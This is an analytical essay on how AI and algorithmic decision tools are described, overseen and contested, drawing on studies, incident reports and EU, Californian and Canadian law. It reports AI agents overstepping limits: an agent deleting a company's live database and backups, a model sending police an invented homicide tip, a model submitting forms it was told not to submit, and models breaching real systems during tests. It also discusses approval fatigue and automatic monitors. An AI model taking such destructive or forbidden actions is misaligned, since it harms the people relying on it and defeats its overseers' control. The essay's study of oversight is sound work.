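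These numbers don't measure whether the decisions are right. The tool may have caught 57 claims that tired caseworkers would have wrongly approved, or it may have cost 57 people money they were owed. The office would have to check the claims against the rules to find out. It should run the same comparison on the claims that the tool recommends approving, since the tool can also recommend approving claims that a caseworker would have denied. Even if the tool improves the decisions, the office should still describe accurately who makes them.

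### Why reviewers go along

People sometimes defer to software for reasons other than trust. In their review of earlier work, Arni and Körtner describe a 2023 study by Albright in which judges followed an algorithm's bail recommendations partly because doing so shielded them from blame if a defendant reoffended. They also cite a 2025 paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, who show that a recommendation can distort decisions by giving people something to lose if they depart from it. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors fits both accounts, because a clerk who rejects the computer's result has to answer for the outcome but could have blamed the computer after accepting it.

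The Swiss caseworkers received a prediction but no recommendation, so they had nothing to override, yet the prediction changed what they did. The employment service wanted them to give early help to people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, they put more effort into people who were predicted to find work soon. They were more likely to see these people again within a month, and these people left unemployment faster. Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers were protecting their reputations, because a supervisor is more likely to blame the caseworker when someone who was predicted to find a job quickly doesn't.

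That explanation fits the data, though the experiment didn't test it directly. The predictions date from 2013 and 2014 and came from fairly simple statistical models, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive a current AI system would be. The pressure from supervisors depends less on the technology. The description "The software offers a second opinion and the caseworker decides" would have been accurate, but it would have left out an effect that worked against the scheme's purpose and that no override rate could have revealed.

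Many laws and policies nevertheless treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required. Worse, he argues, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because having a nominal reviewer gives false reassurance and provides someone to blame for failures. Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

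A blind comparison would be good evidence for that purpose, and an agency could run it in a trial before the tool affects anyone. But Green's pessimism may be too general. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how well frontline staff can oversee a tool. If so, staff could provide a real check on the same software in one office and only a nominal one in another. A national survey of policies couldn't show the difference, so each office would have to measure how well its own staff oversee the tool.

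### The right task and the wrong keys

A description can be right about who decides and what the task is, but leave out what the AI can access. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, had this problem in April 2026 while using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers can test changes without affecting customers. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, the agent deleted the company's live database along with backups, which disrupted the businesses that depended on it.

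The deletion took nine seconds, according to bubbles.town's summary of an account by the founder, Jer Crane. The agent used a token, or digital key, that someone had created for managing web domains. The token could also delete live data held by Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS hadn't realised this, according to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* (2026), which adds that some details of the incident come from the chatbot's own account and should be treated with caution. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and has since changed its system so that such a request no longer deletes data immediately.

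"Works on our staging environment" fairly described the agent's assignment. Nobody at PocketOS was hiding anything, so the publicity test would not have helped. To learn what the agent could do, someone would have had to list the keys it could access and look up what each one permitted, because a key's original purpose is a poor guide to its permissions.

Such a list could be pages long, so a reasonable compromise is for the role description to name the worst thing the agent could do without anyone's approval. At PocketOS, that was deleting every customer's data and the backups. To name the worst case, the delegator has to find out what it is, and that may be more useful than having it in the description.

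That October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several cases from its own work. The cases include models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and models that obtained data that required a token or a fee to access. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

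In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a vague assignment to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model submitted an invented tip saying it had seen someone who matched the description, although the site didn't describe a suspect. The instructions forbade logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", in Anthropic's words as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

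The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September. The website's records marked the tip as spam and it never reached an investigator, but the police called the delay unacceptable. During those ten weeks, anyone at Anthropic who described the project as "tries out example tasks on webpages" would have been sincere, but would have left out that the model had sent the police a tip.

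Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also describes an incident with clearer instructions, in which a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway. Better wording would have helped with the police tip, because those instructions left a gap. In this case the limit already existed, but like a spending cap that appears only in a prompt, it didn't stop the model, so the description "fills in the form but does not submit it" was false.

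An agent can also receive a false description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the mistake came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. An agent that believes its targets are simulated has less reason to hold back, so a false statement about access can worsen its behaviour as well as misinform the people in charge.

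Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as severe as these four. But it took the company a long time to learn what its models had been able to reach. One of the four happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search missed the incident because it left out a set of tests that turned out to have internet access.

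### What an honest sentence would have said

In each of these cases, someone who knew the facts could have written a true role description in a line or two. The descriptions below are based on what courts, journalists and companies later established or reported. Cigna disputes the account used for its description.

| Case | The official version | An honest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | We supply information; our partners decide | "Our software scores how likely you are to repay, and banks refuse almost everyone whose score is too low." |
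| Polish job centres | The system advises; a clerk decides | "A computer puts you in a group that limits the help you can apply for; a clerk can change it, but does so for fewer than one person in 100." |
| Cigna | A medical director reviewed your claim | "Software picks out tests that don't match our list, and a doctor signs the refusals in batches without opening the files." |
| PocketOS | Works on the staging environment | "Works on the staging environment, but can also delete all our customers' live data and the backups without asking anyone." |
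| Police tip | Makes up and performs example tasks on webpages | "Makes up tasks on real websites chosen at random and can send forms to whoever runs them, before anyone here has read what it wrote." |
| Government form | Fills in the form and stops | "Fills in a real government form; we have told it to stop before submitting, but it is able to submit." |
| Cybersecurity tests | Attacks simulated targets with no internet access | "Attacks targets that we believe are simulated; we have not confirmed that it is cut off from the internet." |

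People in a meeting would probably have rejected the last four sentences. A manager who read the PocketOS sentence aloud would have asked why a staging task needed that key, and the simplest fix would have been to take the key away. The original description would then have been true. Anthropic took a similar step after the fact, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

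The sentences about influence are harder to fix, because changing a setting doesn't remove a habit of deference. SCHUFA doesn't control how banks use its scores. The Polish sentence gives a national average, which would have been wrong for the offices where clerks did weigh each case. A local office would need its own figure and would have to keep it current, since a new version of the tool or a month with half the staff away could change it. Office A might write: "Software recommends which claims to deny, and a caseworker makes the final decision; when we last checked, in March, about one denial in five would have been an approval without the software." By the following March, the office would have to repeat the blind review or stop using the sentence.

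## Whether clear descriptions make oversight easier

Writing an honest description and keeping it up to date takes effort, and the main practical argument for doing it is that the description should help whoever watches the AI. An overseer who has read it knows what to expect, so she should notice departures if she has time to look for them.

### What would count as evidence

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether clear descriptions make oversight easier. Such an experiment would have people oversee the same agent making the same errors, and vary only the description of its role. Existing studies of people supervising agents provide indirect evidence, because they either give everyone the same clear task or vary some other kind of description. Research on human employees offers an analogy.

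How much a description helps also depends on the type of error. Suppose the shop's agent is allowed to offer up to £20 in credit for late parcels. Anyone who knows the limit can see that a £50 credit is outside the agent's role. A £20 credit for a parcel that arrived on time is within the role but still wrong, and the manager can discover this only by checking the courier's records. Most experiments have used planted mistakes like the undeserved £20 credit, so they may understate how much a description helps people catch breaches like the £50 credit.

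### Clear tasks and missed errors

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, exchanging currency and planning a trip. The assistant ran on OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 model. It wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. All participants could read the task, but their group determined whether they could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither.

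Three of the original plans were flawed and three were correct. Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted both kinds at about the same average rate, roughly 87 percent. The plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, although the assistant could take only one action per step. About 84 percent of these participants trusted it, and it failed every time. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, because the assistant still got the right result about three times in four with the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill.

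Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it sometimes damaged plans that had been correct. Approving each action helped most with the trip, where the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose from about 5 percent to about 22 percent when people could step in. The argument for clear descriptions predicts this improvement, since participants could compare the itinerary with the written request, but most of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

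The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also had a clear task. They could reopen a full list of requirements at any time, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects in the agent's code. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

Most of the programmers tried to check. In six of the 71 cases, they relied entirely on the automatic tests, which they knew covered only basic functions. In 23 more, they made only general checks, such as rerunning an example they had been given. In 40 cases, they examined something that a requirement made risky, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. In the remaining two of the 71 cases, they fixed the defect in other ways.

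A clear requirement may not be enough to make errors easy to catch. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the standard example might not reveal the error. The requirement helped only a programmer who worked out what a violation would look like, for example by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the balance was zero.

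Beginners fixed about 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers about 57 percent, so a delegator who gives both groups the same description shouldn't expect the same oversight from them.

### Changing what the overseer reads

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They studied an agent that answers questions by using a web browser and keeps a long record of its steps. In their first study, the agent calculated a family's savings from annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. It assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and only two of the 12 participants noticed.

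The researchers then showed people a list of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. In an exploratory study, participants recognised 65 percent of wrong answers with this list and 39 percent with a flowchart of the agent's steps. But each format came with different questions, so the ones shown with the list may have been easier.

A controlled study with 12 new participants avoided that problem by balancing the questions. It compared the agent's ordinary record with a version that added the list and linked each item to the relevant evidence. The counts below are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

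| | Ordinary record | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The list saved time and may have prevented some false alarms, but people caught no more errors with it, and they were more confident in their answers when they missed one. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a large gain or loss in accuracy. Many also repeated the agent's search, which may have hidden a benefit to busier people.

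Misplaced confidence may have risen because the researchers based the list on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick. One participant accepted a result because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. A role description such as "Changes no orders" could reassure people in the same way, even if nobody has checked that the agent is unable to change them.

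*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) used three experiments to test short notes on how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. The notes helped people and AI perform better together. People could correct the failures the notes described, and they tended to rely more on the AI in the remaining cases.

These notes described the AI's behaviour rather than its role, and they probably helped because they contained something the overseer didn't already know. If the shop has found that its agent is often wrong about parcels from abroad, adding this to the description "answers questions about delivery dates" might help the manager more than improving the existing wording.

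### Approval fatigue

Someone who has stopped reading can miss even an obvious breach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users who kept clicking "approve" on Claude Code's permission requests gradually paid less attention, which it calls approval fatigue.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a coding study with 1,053 hired testers, Anthropic replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

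The testers didn't need a role description to see that the command was dangerous, so a better description would probably have helped few of them. But they were working in a test environment, and people protecting their own code might be more careful. Anthropic was also replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly.

Users object much more often when Claude presents a plan for a whole job, rejecting 39 percent of plans. People may pay more attention to one description of the work than to the last of many small questions about it. If so, an agent should describe the job at the start and rarely interrupt after that. But a user might reject a plan because she prefers another approach rather than because she has found a mistake. Participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted flawed plans as readily as correct ones.

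Clear descriptions may be more useful to oversight software. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. In one case inside the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check caught the mismatch. If the request had been "sort out billing access", the check would have had less to compare the action with. The wording of the task helped expose the breach, though this is only one company's example.

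### Disagreement about written rules

Two careful overseers can still disagree about whether an agent has broken a rule. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three AI models judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's full Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48 percent of the responses, compared with about 36 percent each for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42.

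In one case, a user asked for details of a bank's loan approval method. The model replied that it had no access to any bank's method and gave a simplified teaching example. Claude judged this acceptable, but o3 found a violation because the reply had no disclaimer about financial advice. The judges disagreed about whether a teaching example counts as advice. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the rules, not to oversights.

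The requests were designed to force a choice between two values, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests. Newer models might also agree more. It is unclear whether a one-sentence role description would do better than the Spec. The role description covers a single job, which leaves less to argue about, but it lacks the Spec's definitions and examples.

The judges could also agree on a verdict that left out something important. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but all the replies counted as compliant. An overseer who checks only whether an agent stayed within its role could likewise miss that it did the job badly.

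### Trust that spreads between tasks

A familiar name for a role may make oversight worse if it leads people to expect too much. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, used them to predict how people generalise, and compared those predictions with eight models' performance.

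The results depended on how much error users would tolerate. GPT-4 matched expectations best for people who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. For people who wanted to be 99 percent sure, it did worst of the eight models, although by a small margin. Seeing a capable model succeed could make people too confident about questions it would get wrong.

Vafa and colleagues describe an older model that correctly tracked which positions players held in a football match after several swaps. Participants who saw this became more confident that the model would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong. A person who could answer the first question would almost certainly have answered the second correctly too.

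Those models are now obsolete, and GPT-4's ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Findings about how people judge AI may stay relevant for longer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy on each task was fixed. People whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three or four points higher. Within each task, people adjusted their estimates only about half as fast as the evidence warranted.

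It can be reasonable to expect a model that does one task well to do others well, since this is often true. But people may also expect an AI to behave as a person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices substantially better than an AI's, and they overestimated how closely the AI's choices would resemble human ones.

None of these experiments tested role names, so they are indirect evidence against relying on clear descriptions. Still, a phrase that everyone understands easily may be more dangerous than a clumsier one that lists what the agent does. Because "Handles returns" sounds like one job, a manager who has watched the agent print 100 correct return labels might assume that it can also judge whether a damaged lamp qualifies for a refund. "Prints return labels; staff decide refunds" would give her less reason to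 assume that.

### What research on human jobs adds

Psychologists studied a similar problem in human workers long before language models existed. QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a summary of this research, defines role ambiguity as uncertainty about one's responsibilities, the behaviour that others expect, and the standards for success. Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of about −0.21 between role ambiguity and job performance. People who were less sure of their role tended to perform slightly worse, but differences in ambiguity accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in performance (the square of the correlation).

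Other reviews had similar results. *Work Role Ambiguity, Job Satisfaction, and Job Performance* combined 39 studies and found that ambiguity was only very weakly related to performance. *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples covering 35,265 employees and again found a negative relationship. But these correlations don't show that clearer roles cause better work. People who are struggling may find their jobs more confusing, and managers may explain more to the employees they like.

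The analogy is also imperfect because these studies are about the person doing the job, not the person supervising it. The closest AI equivalent is an agent that works better with a clearer role, as ChatDev's agents did when Cemri and colleagues improved their role descriptions. The research may be more relevant to the overseer's own job. If the support manager doesn't know whether she should check the size of credits, their fairness or the tone of the replies, she may check none of them well.

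### Easily described jobs may be easier to check

A company might compare its records of described and undescribed roles to see whether descriptions make oversight easier. The comparison could easily mislead, because jobs that people can describe in a sentence are often simpler, and errors in simple work are easier to see. In an invented example, overseers catch 75 percent of errors in simple work and 25 percent in complicated work, whether or not the work has been described. If more of the described roles are simple, they will show a higher catch rate even though the descriptions had no effect.

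| | Clearly described roles | Vaguely described roles |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in simple work | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 |
| Errors caught in complicated work | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| All errors caught | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

The clearly described roles appear 30 percentage points safer, although the descriptions had no effect. Real differences between tasks can be even larger. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed between 8 and 75 percent of hidden defects, depending on the task.

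Careful managers could distort the comparison further. A manager who writes a precise description may also read more of the agent's work, choose better tools and train her staff. Assigning descriptions at random would remove her influence, which would persist even if simple jobs were compared only with other simple jobs.

### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment could use a recording of the shop's agent handling 100 complaints. The researchers would plant a few actions outside the agent's role, such as a £50 credit or a changed address, and a few mistakes within that role, such as a credit for a parcel that arrived on time. Most of the agent's work would have to be correct, because people search harder when they expect errors. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly in the later tasks.

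Every overseer would see the same recording and have access to the same courier records. The researchers would assign each person at random to one of three groups:

- **Precise description:** "Answers delivery questions and offers up to £20 in credit for late parcels; it changes no orders or addresses, and you answer for its decisions."
- **Vague description:** "Looks after customers with delivery problems, and you answer for its decisions."
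- **No role description:** The overseer learns only that an AI agent did the work and that she answers for its decisions.

All three groups would also need the shop's full rules. Otherwise only the first group would know about the £20 limit, and it would do better simply because the others couldn't know that £50 was wrong. If everyone had the rules, the experiment would measure whether a short sentence helps people notice a breach they could have recognised without it.

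The researchers should measure false alarms as well as detection, because an overseer can catch every error by objecting to everything. A standard measure of how well people tell errors from correct work is

d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of correct actions flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For example, one group might flag 60 percent of errors and 30 percent of correct actions, while another flags 45 percent and 5 percent.

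| | Group that flags more | Group that flags less |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 12 | 9 |
| False alarms, out of 980 correct actions | 294 | 49 |
| d′ | 0.78 | 1.52 |

The group that flags less is better at telling errors from correct work, although it catches fewer errors. A shop checking £20 credits would probably prefer that result, while a hospital checking drug doses might accept more false alarms to catch more errors. The researchers should also record how long people take, since a description that saves an hour without reducing detection would still be useful.

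The experiment would have to be much larger than most studies of people supervising agents. Suppose overseers without a precise description catch 40 percent of errors, close to the rate for hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, and a precise description raises this to 50 percent. If each person judges one planted error, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level requires roughly

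n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

people per group, or about 1,150 in total. That is close to the number of testers Anthropic hired. Giving each overseer several errors would reduce the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the next. The researchers should plant some errors early and some late, since a description that works for the first ten complaints may have no effect by the ninetieth.

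If the argument for clear descriptions is right, the precise sentence should mainly help people catch the £50 credit and the changed address. It should make little difference to the undeserved £20, which they can find only by looking at the courier's records. If it helped equally with all three, it might only be making people more attentive, and a reminder to check carefully might work just as well.

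A fourth group could receive a precise but false description, such as "the payment system blocks any credit above £20". If these overseers missed more £50 credits than people given no description, a delegator who hadn't checked her description would do better to keep it from her staff.

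## Whether clear descriptions help people contest decisions

The shop's manager can open the courier's records when she doubts her agent, but a customer whose credit the agent refused can't. People affected by a decision usually know only what the organisation chooses to tell them, so they may depend on a role description more than the overseer does.

Suppose Office A has denied a claimant benefits, and she has read the office's honest one-sentence description of its software. To challenge the denial, she needs to know that an AI was involved, what it contributed, what it relied on, and who can change the outcome.

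| What she needs to know | What the sentence gives her | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI was involved | Software plays a part in claims like hers | Whether it recommended anything about her own claim |
| What it contributed | It recommends denials, and it changes about one in five | Whether hers is one of them |
| What it relied on | Nothing | The facts in her file behind the recommendation, and any errors in them |
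| Who can change the outcome | A caseworker | Which one, how to reach them and by what date |

The outcome of the appeal will often depend on the gap in the third row. If the software matched her to a stranger's payroll record, she can win by proving the error, but only if she learns that the record was the reason. A one-sentence description that covers thousands of claims can't include the reason for the decision on hers.

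She may not need all four. Nick van Terheyden got Cigna to reverse its refusal without knowing about the software, because he could argue that his blood test was medically necessary. Knowing the AI's role helps with other complaints, for example that nobody opened the file or that the system treats a whole group of people badly.

Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of both the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Most other laws started with just one of these.

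### Laws that require a stated purpose

Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation*, by a group of European data protection authorities, describes "improving users' experience" as usually too vague to be a specific purpose. The description "looks after our customers" would be no more specific.

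A stated purpose gives people grounds to complain when their data is used for something else, even if they can't show that a decision was wrong. If the benefits office tells claimants that it collects payslips to assess their claims, then passes the payslips to a tool that ranks tenants for the housing department, a claimant can object whatever her rank. The office might reply that the two purposes are compatible, which is easier to argue if the original purpose was vague. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are connected and how the new use affects her.

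California has written a similar rule for automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency formally proposed it in November 2024, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). Mondaq's *Automated decision making under the microscope* explains that the final version covers significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, credit, education and health care. Before using the technology for one of these decisions, a business must give people notice of the purpose. An early draft, which JD Supra summarised, ruled out generic phrases such as "to improve our services", and the final rules still require a specific purpose. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

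Besides the notice, the rules generally require a business to let people opt out of the automated decision, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

But they apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A reviewer counts as a human decision-maker only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. So a lender whose staff confirm every recommendation without reading it owes its applicants a notice. But the lender is the first to judge whether its staff really review anything. An applicant who receives no notice can't tell whether a person considered her application or the lender overestimated its reviewers. The notice is therefore most likely to be missing where a false description does the most damage.

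Canada's federal government requires more of its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a prominent plain-language notice before any decision made wholly or "in part" by a system. This wording avoids California's problem, because a department can't get out of the duty by pointing to a human reviewer. After the decision, the department must give the person a meaningful explanation of how and why it was made. For systems with more than a minor impact, a 2023 revision specified that the explanation should cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and the main factors behind the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also lists recourse as a requirement.

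In principle, this gives a claimant almost everything in the table above. But the Directive is an administrative policy, so a claimant whose department ignores it would normally have to use the ordinary routes of appeal. The government last updated the Directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

### Reasons for one decision

An Austrian dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract has done more than any of these notices to settle what an explanation must contain. A phone company turned down a customer, whom the courts call CK, after an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the firm had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

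That describes a method in plain language, but CK could do nothing with it. The description may also have been false. According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, the information the firm sent her suggested that she was creditworthy, but the assessment that lost her the contract had rated her as not creditworthy.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who called for extremely detailed disclosure instead. The expert wanted the firm to hand over the data it had used, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check this information.

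When the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges rejected both approaches in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). They reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest a decision that a machine makes alone. People can't use that right properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step gives them that understanding. The company must instead explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can see which of her data it used and how.

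The word "actually" means that even a simple explanation has to match what happened. If the real assessment differed from the result that the firm reported to CK, the firm has to explain the difference. The explanation also has to be understandable, so an accurate formula that nobody can follow isn't enough. An honest role description has to meet the same two conditions, although it covers a whole class of decisions and the judgment concerns one.

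The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Philosophers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a benefits tool adds up points and recommends denial at 50 or more, and a claimant has 56.

| Reason for the points | Points | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| No recent payslip | 24 | 32 |
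| A gap in her address history | 18 | 38 |
| A bank account shared with another adult | 14 | 42 |

Removing any one of these brings her below 50, so the office could truthfully tell her three different things. If it says "With a recent payslip, you would have passed", she can win at once if she sent one and the office lost it. If it says "Without the shared account, you would have passed", she might ask a lawyer whether the office may penalise people whose carers help with their money. An office that gives only one of the three can choose the one least likely to cause it trouble. It should tell her each single change that would have altered the result, or at least the largest few if there are many.

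Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

### When a provider calls its system narrow

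The AI Act rewards narrow roles directly. It places strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, education and public benefits, which the law lists in an appendix called Annex III. But *Article 6* on the European Commission's website lets the provider, usually the company that developed the system, treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

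- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate things like someone's health, reliability or economic situation.

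A tool described as "sorts benefit claims into two queues" might only separate housing forms from disability forms. That would probably qualify as a narrow procedural task, since the law firm Freshfields gives the classification of documents as an example. But the same description also fits a tool that uses income and medical history to put suspicious claimants in the slower queue, which would be profiling them. The description leaves out what information the tool relies on, and that could determine which law applies.

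The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) addresses some ways a provider might take advantage of this. The provider's description must be unambiguous about the system's scope and intended use. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that the exemption doesn't cover part of a larger system, including a system of agents, if the larger system's combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* concludes that businesses can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into modules.

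That last point matters for anyone who splits a job until each part can pass the describability test. Four agents that each "perform a procedural task" can together decide who gets a loan, much as the shop's four agents decided whom to treat generously. Under the draft, a regulator would look at the whole system. The draft isn't binding, though, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

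Providers who exempt themselves must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, would have dropped the registration requirement. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, objected that even regulators might not have known which companies had exempted themselves. They could have demanded the documentation, but only from companies they already knew about.

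The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the registration but removed two items from it. *Annex VIII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows the deleted wording, so readers can compare the two versions. The entries below are invented.

| Item | What a provider might write | Required since July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | "Sorts benefit claims into two queues" | Yes |
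| Condition for the exemption | "Narrow procedural task" | Yes |
| Short summary of the grounds | "Sorts by type of form only, and both queues move at the same speed" | No |
| Countries where the system is available | "Austria and Spain" | No |

The third row was the useful one. A claimant who had waited four months while her neighbour waited two weeks could have challenged the factual claim that "both queues move at the same speed", whereas an outsider can't do much to refute a legal label like "narrow procedural task".

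EU legislators defend the deletion on the grounds that exempt systems pose no significant risk and that national authorities can still request the full assessment. This is a fair answer for a regulator with the staff to make such requests, but it doesn't help a claimant, who has no right to see the assessment. Still, she has lost less than EDRi's criticism might suggest. The entry for an exempt system never had to name the offices that use it, so even the older version would not have told her that her own benefits office had bought the tool. The people who lose most are probably journalists and researchers, who could have compared the grounds that many companies gave. For high-risk systems in policing, migration and asylum, the European Commission's text of *Article 49* places the entries in a section that the public can't see.

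The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so a provider that wrongly exempts its system also deprives claimants of that right. The public entry no longer gives them a reason to suspect that the exemption is wrong.

As of December 2026, the CK judgment is more useful to most people in the EU than the right to an explanation in Article 86. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2026 as the start date for this right, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems in the Annex III areas to 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can do with the right before then. Systems already on the market by that date will be exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, and public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research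 programme, expresses doubt that the right will achieve much even after that, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already contains a similar right.

### Public registers of algorithms

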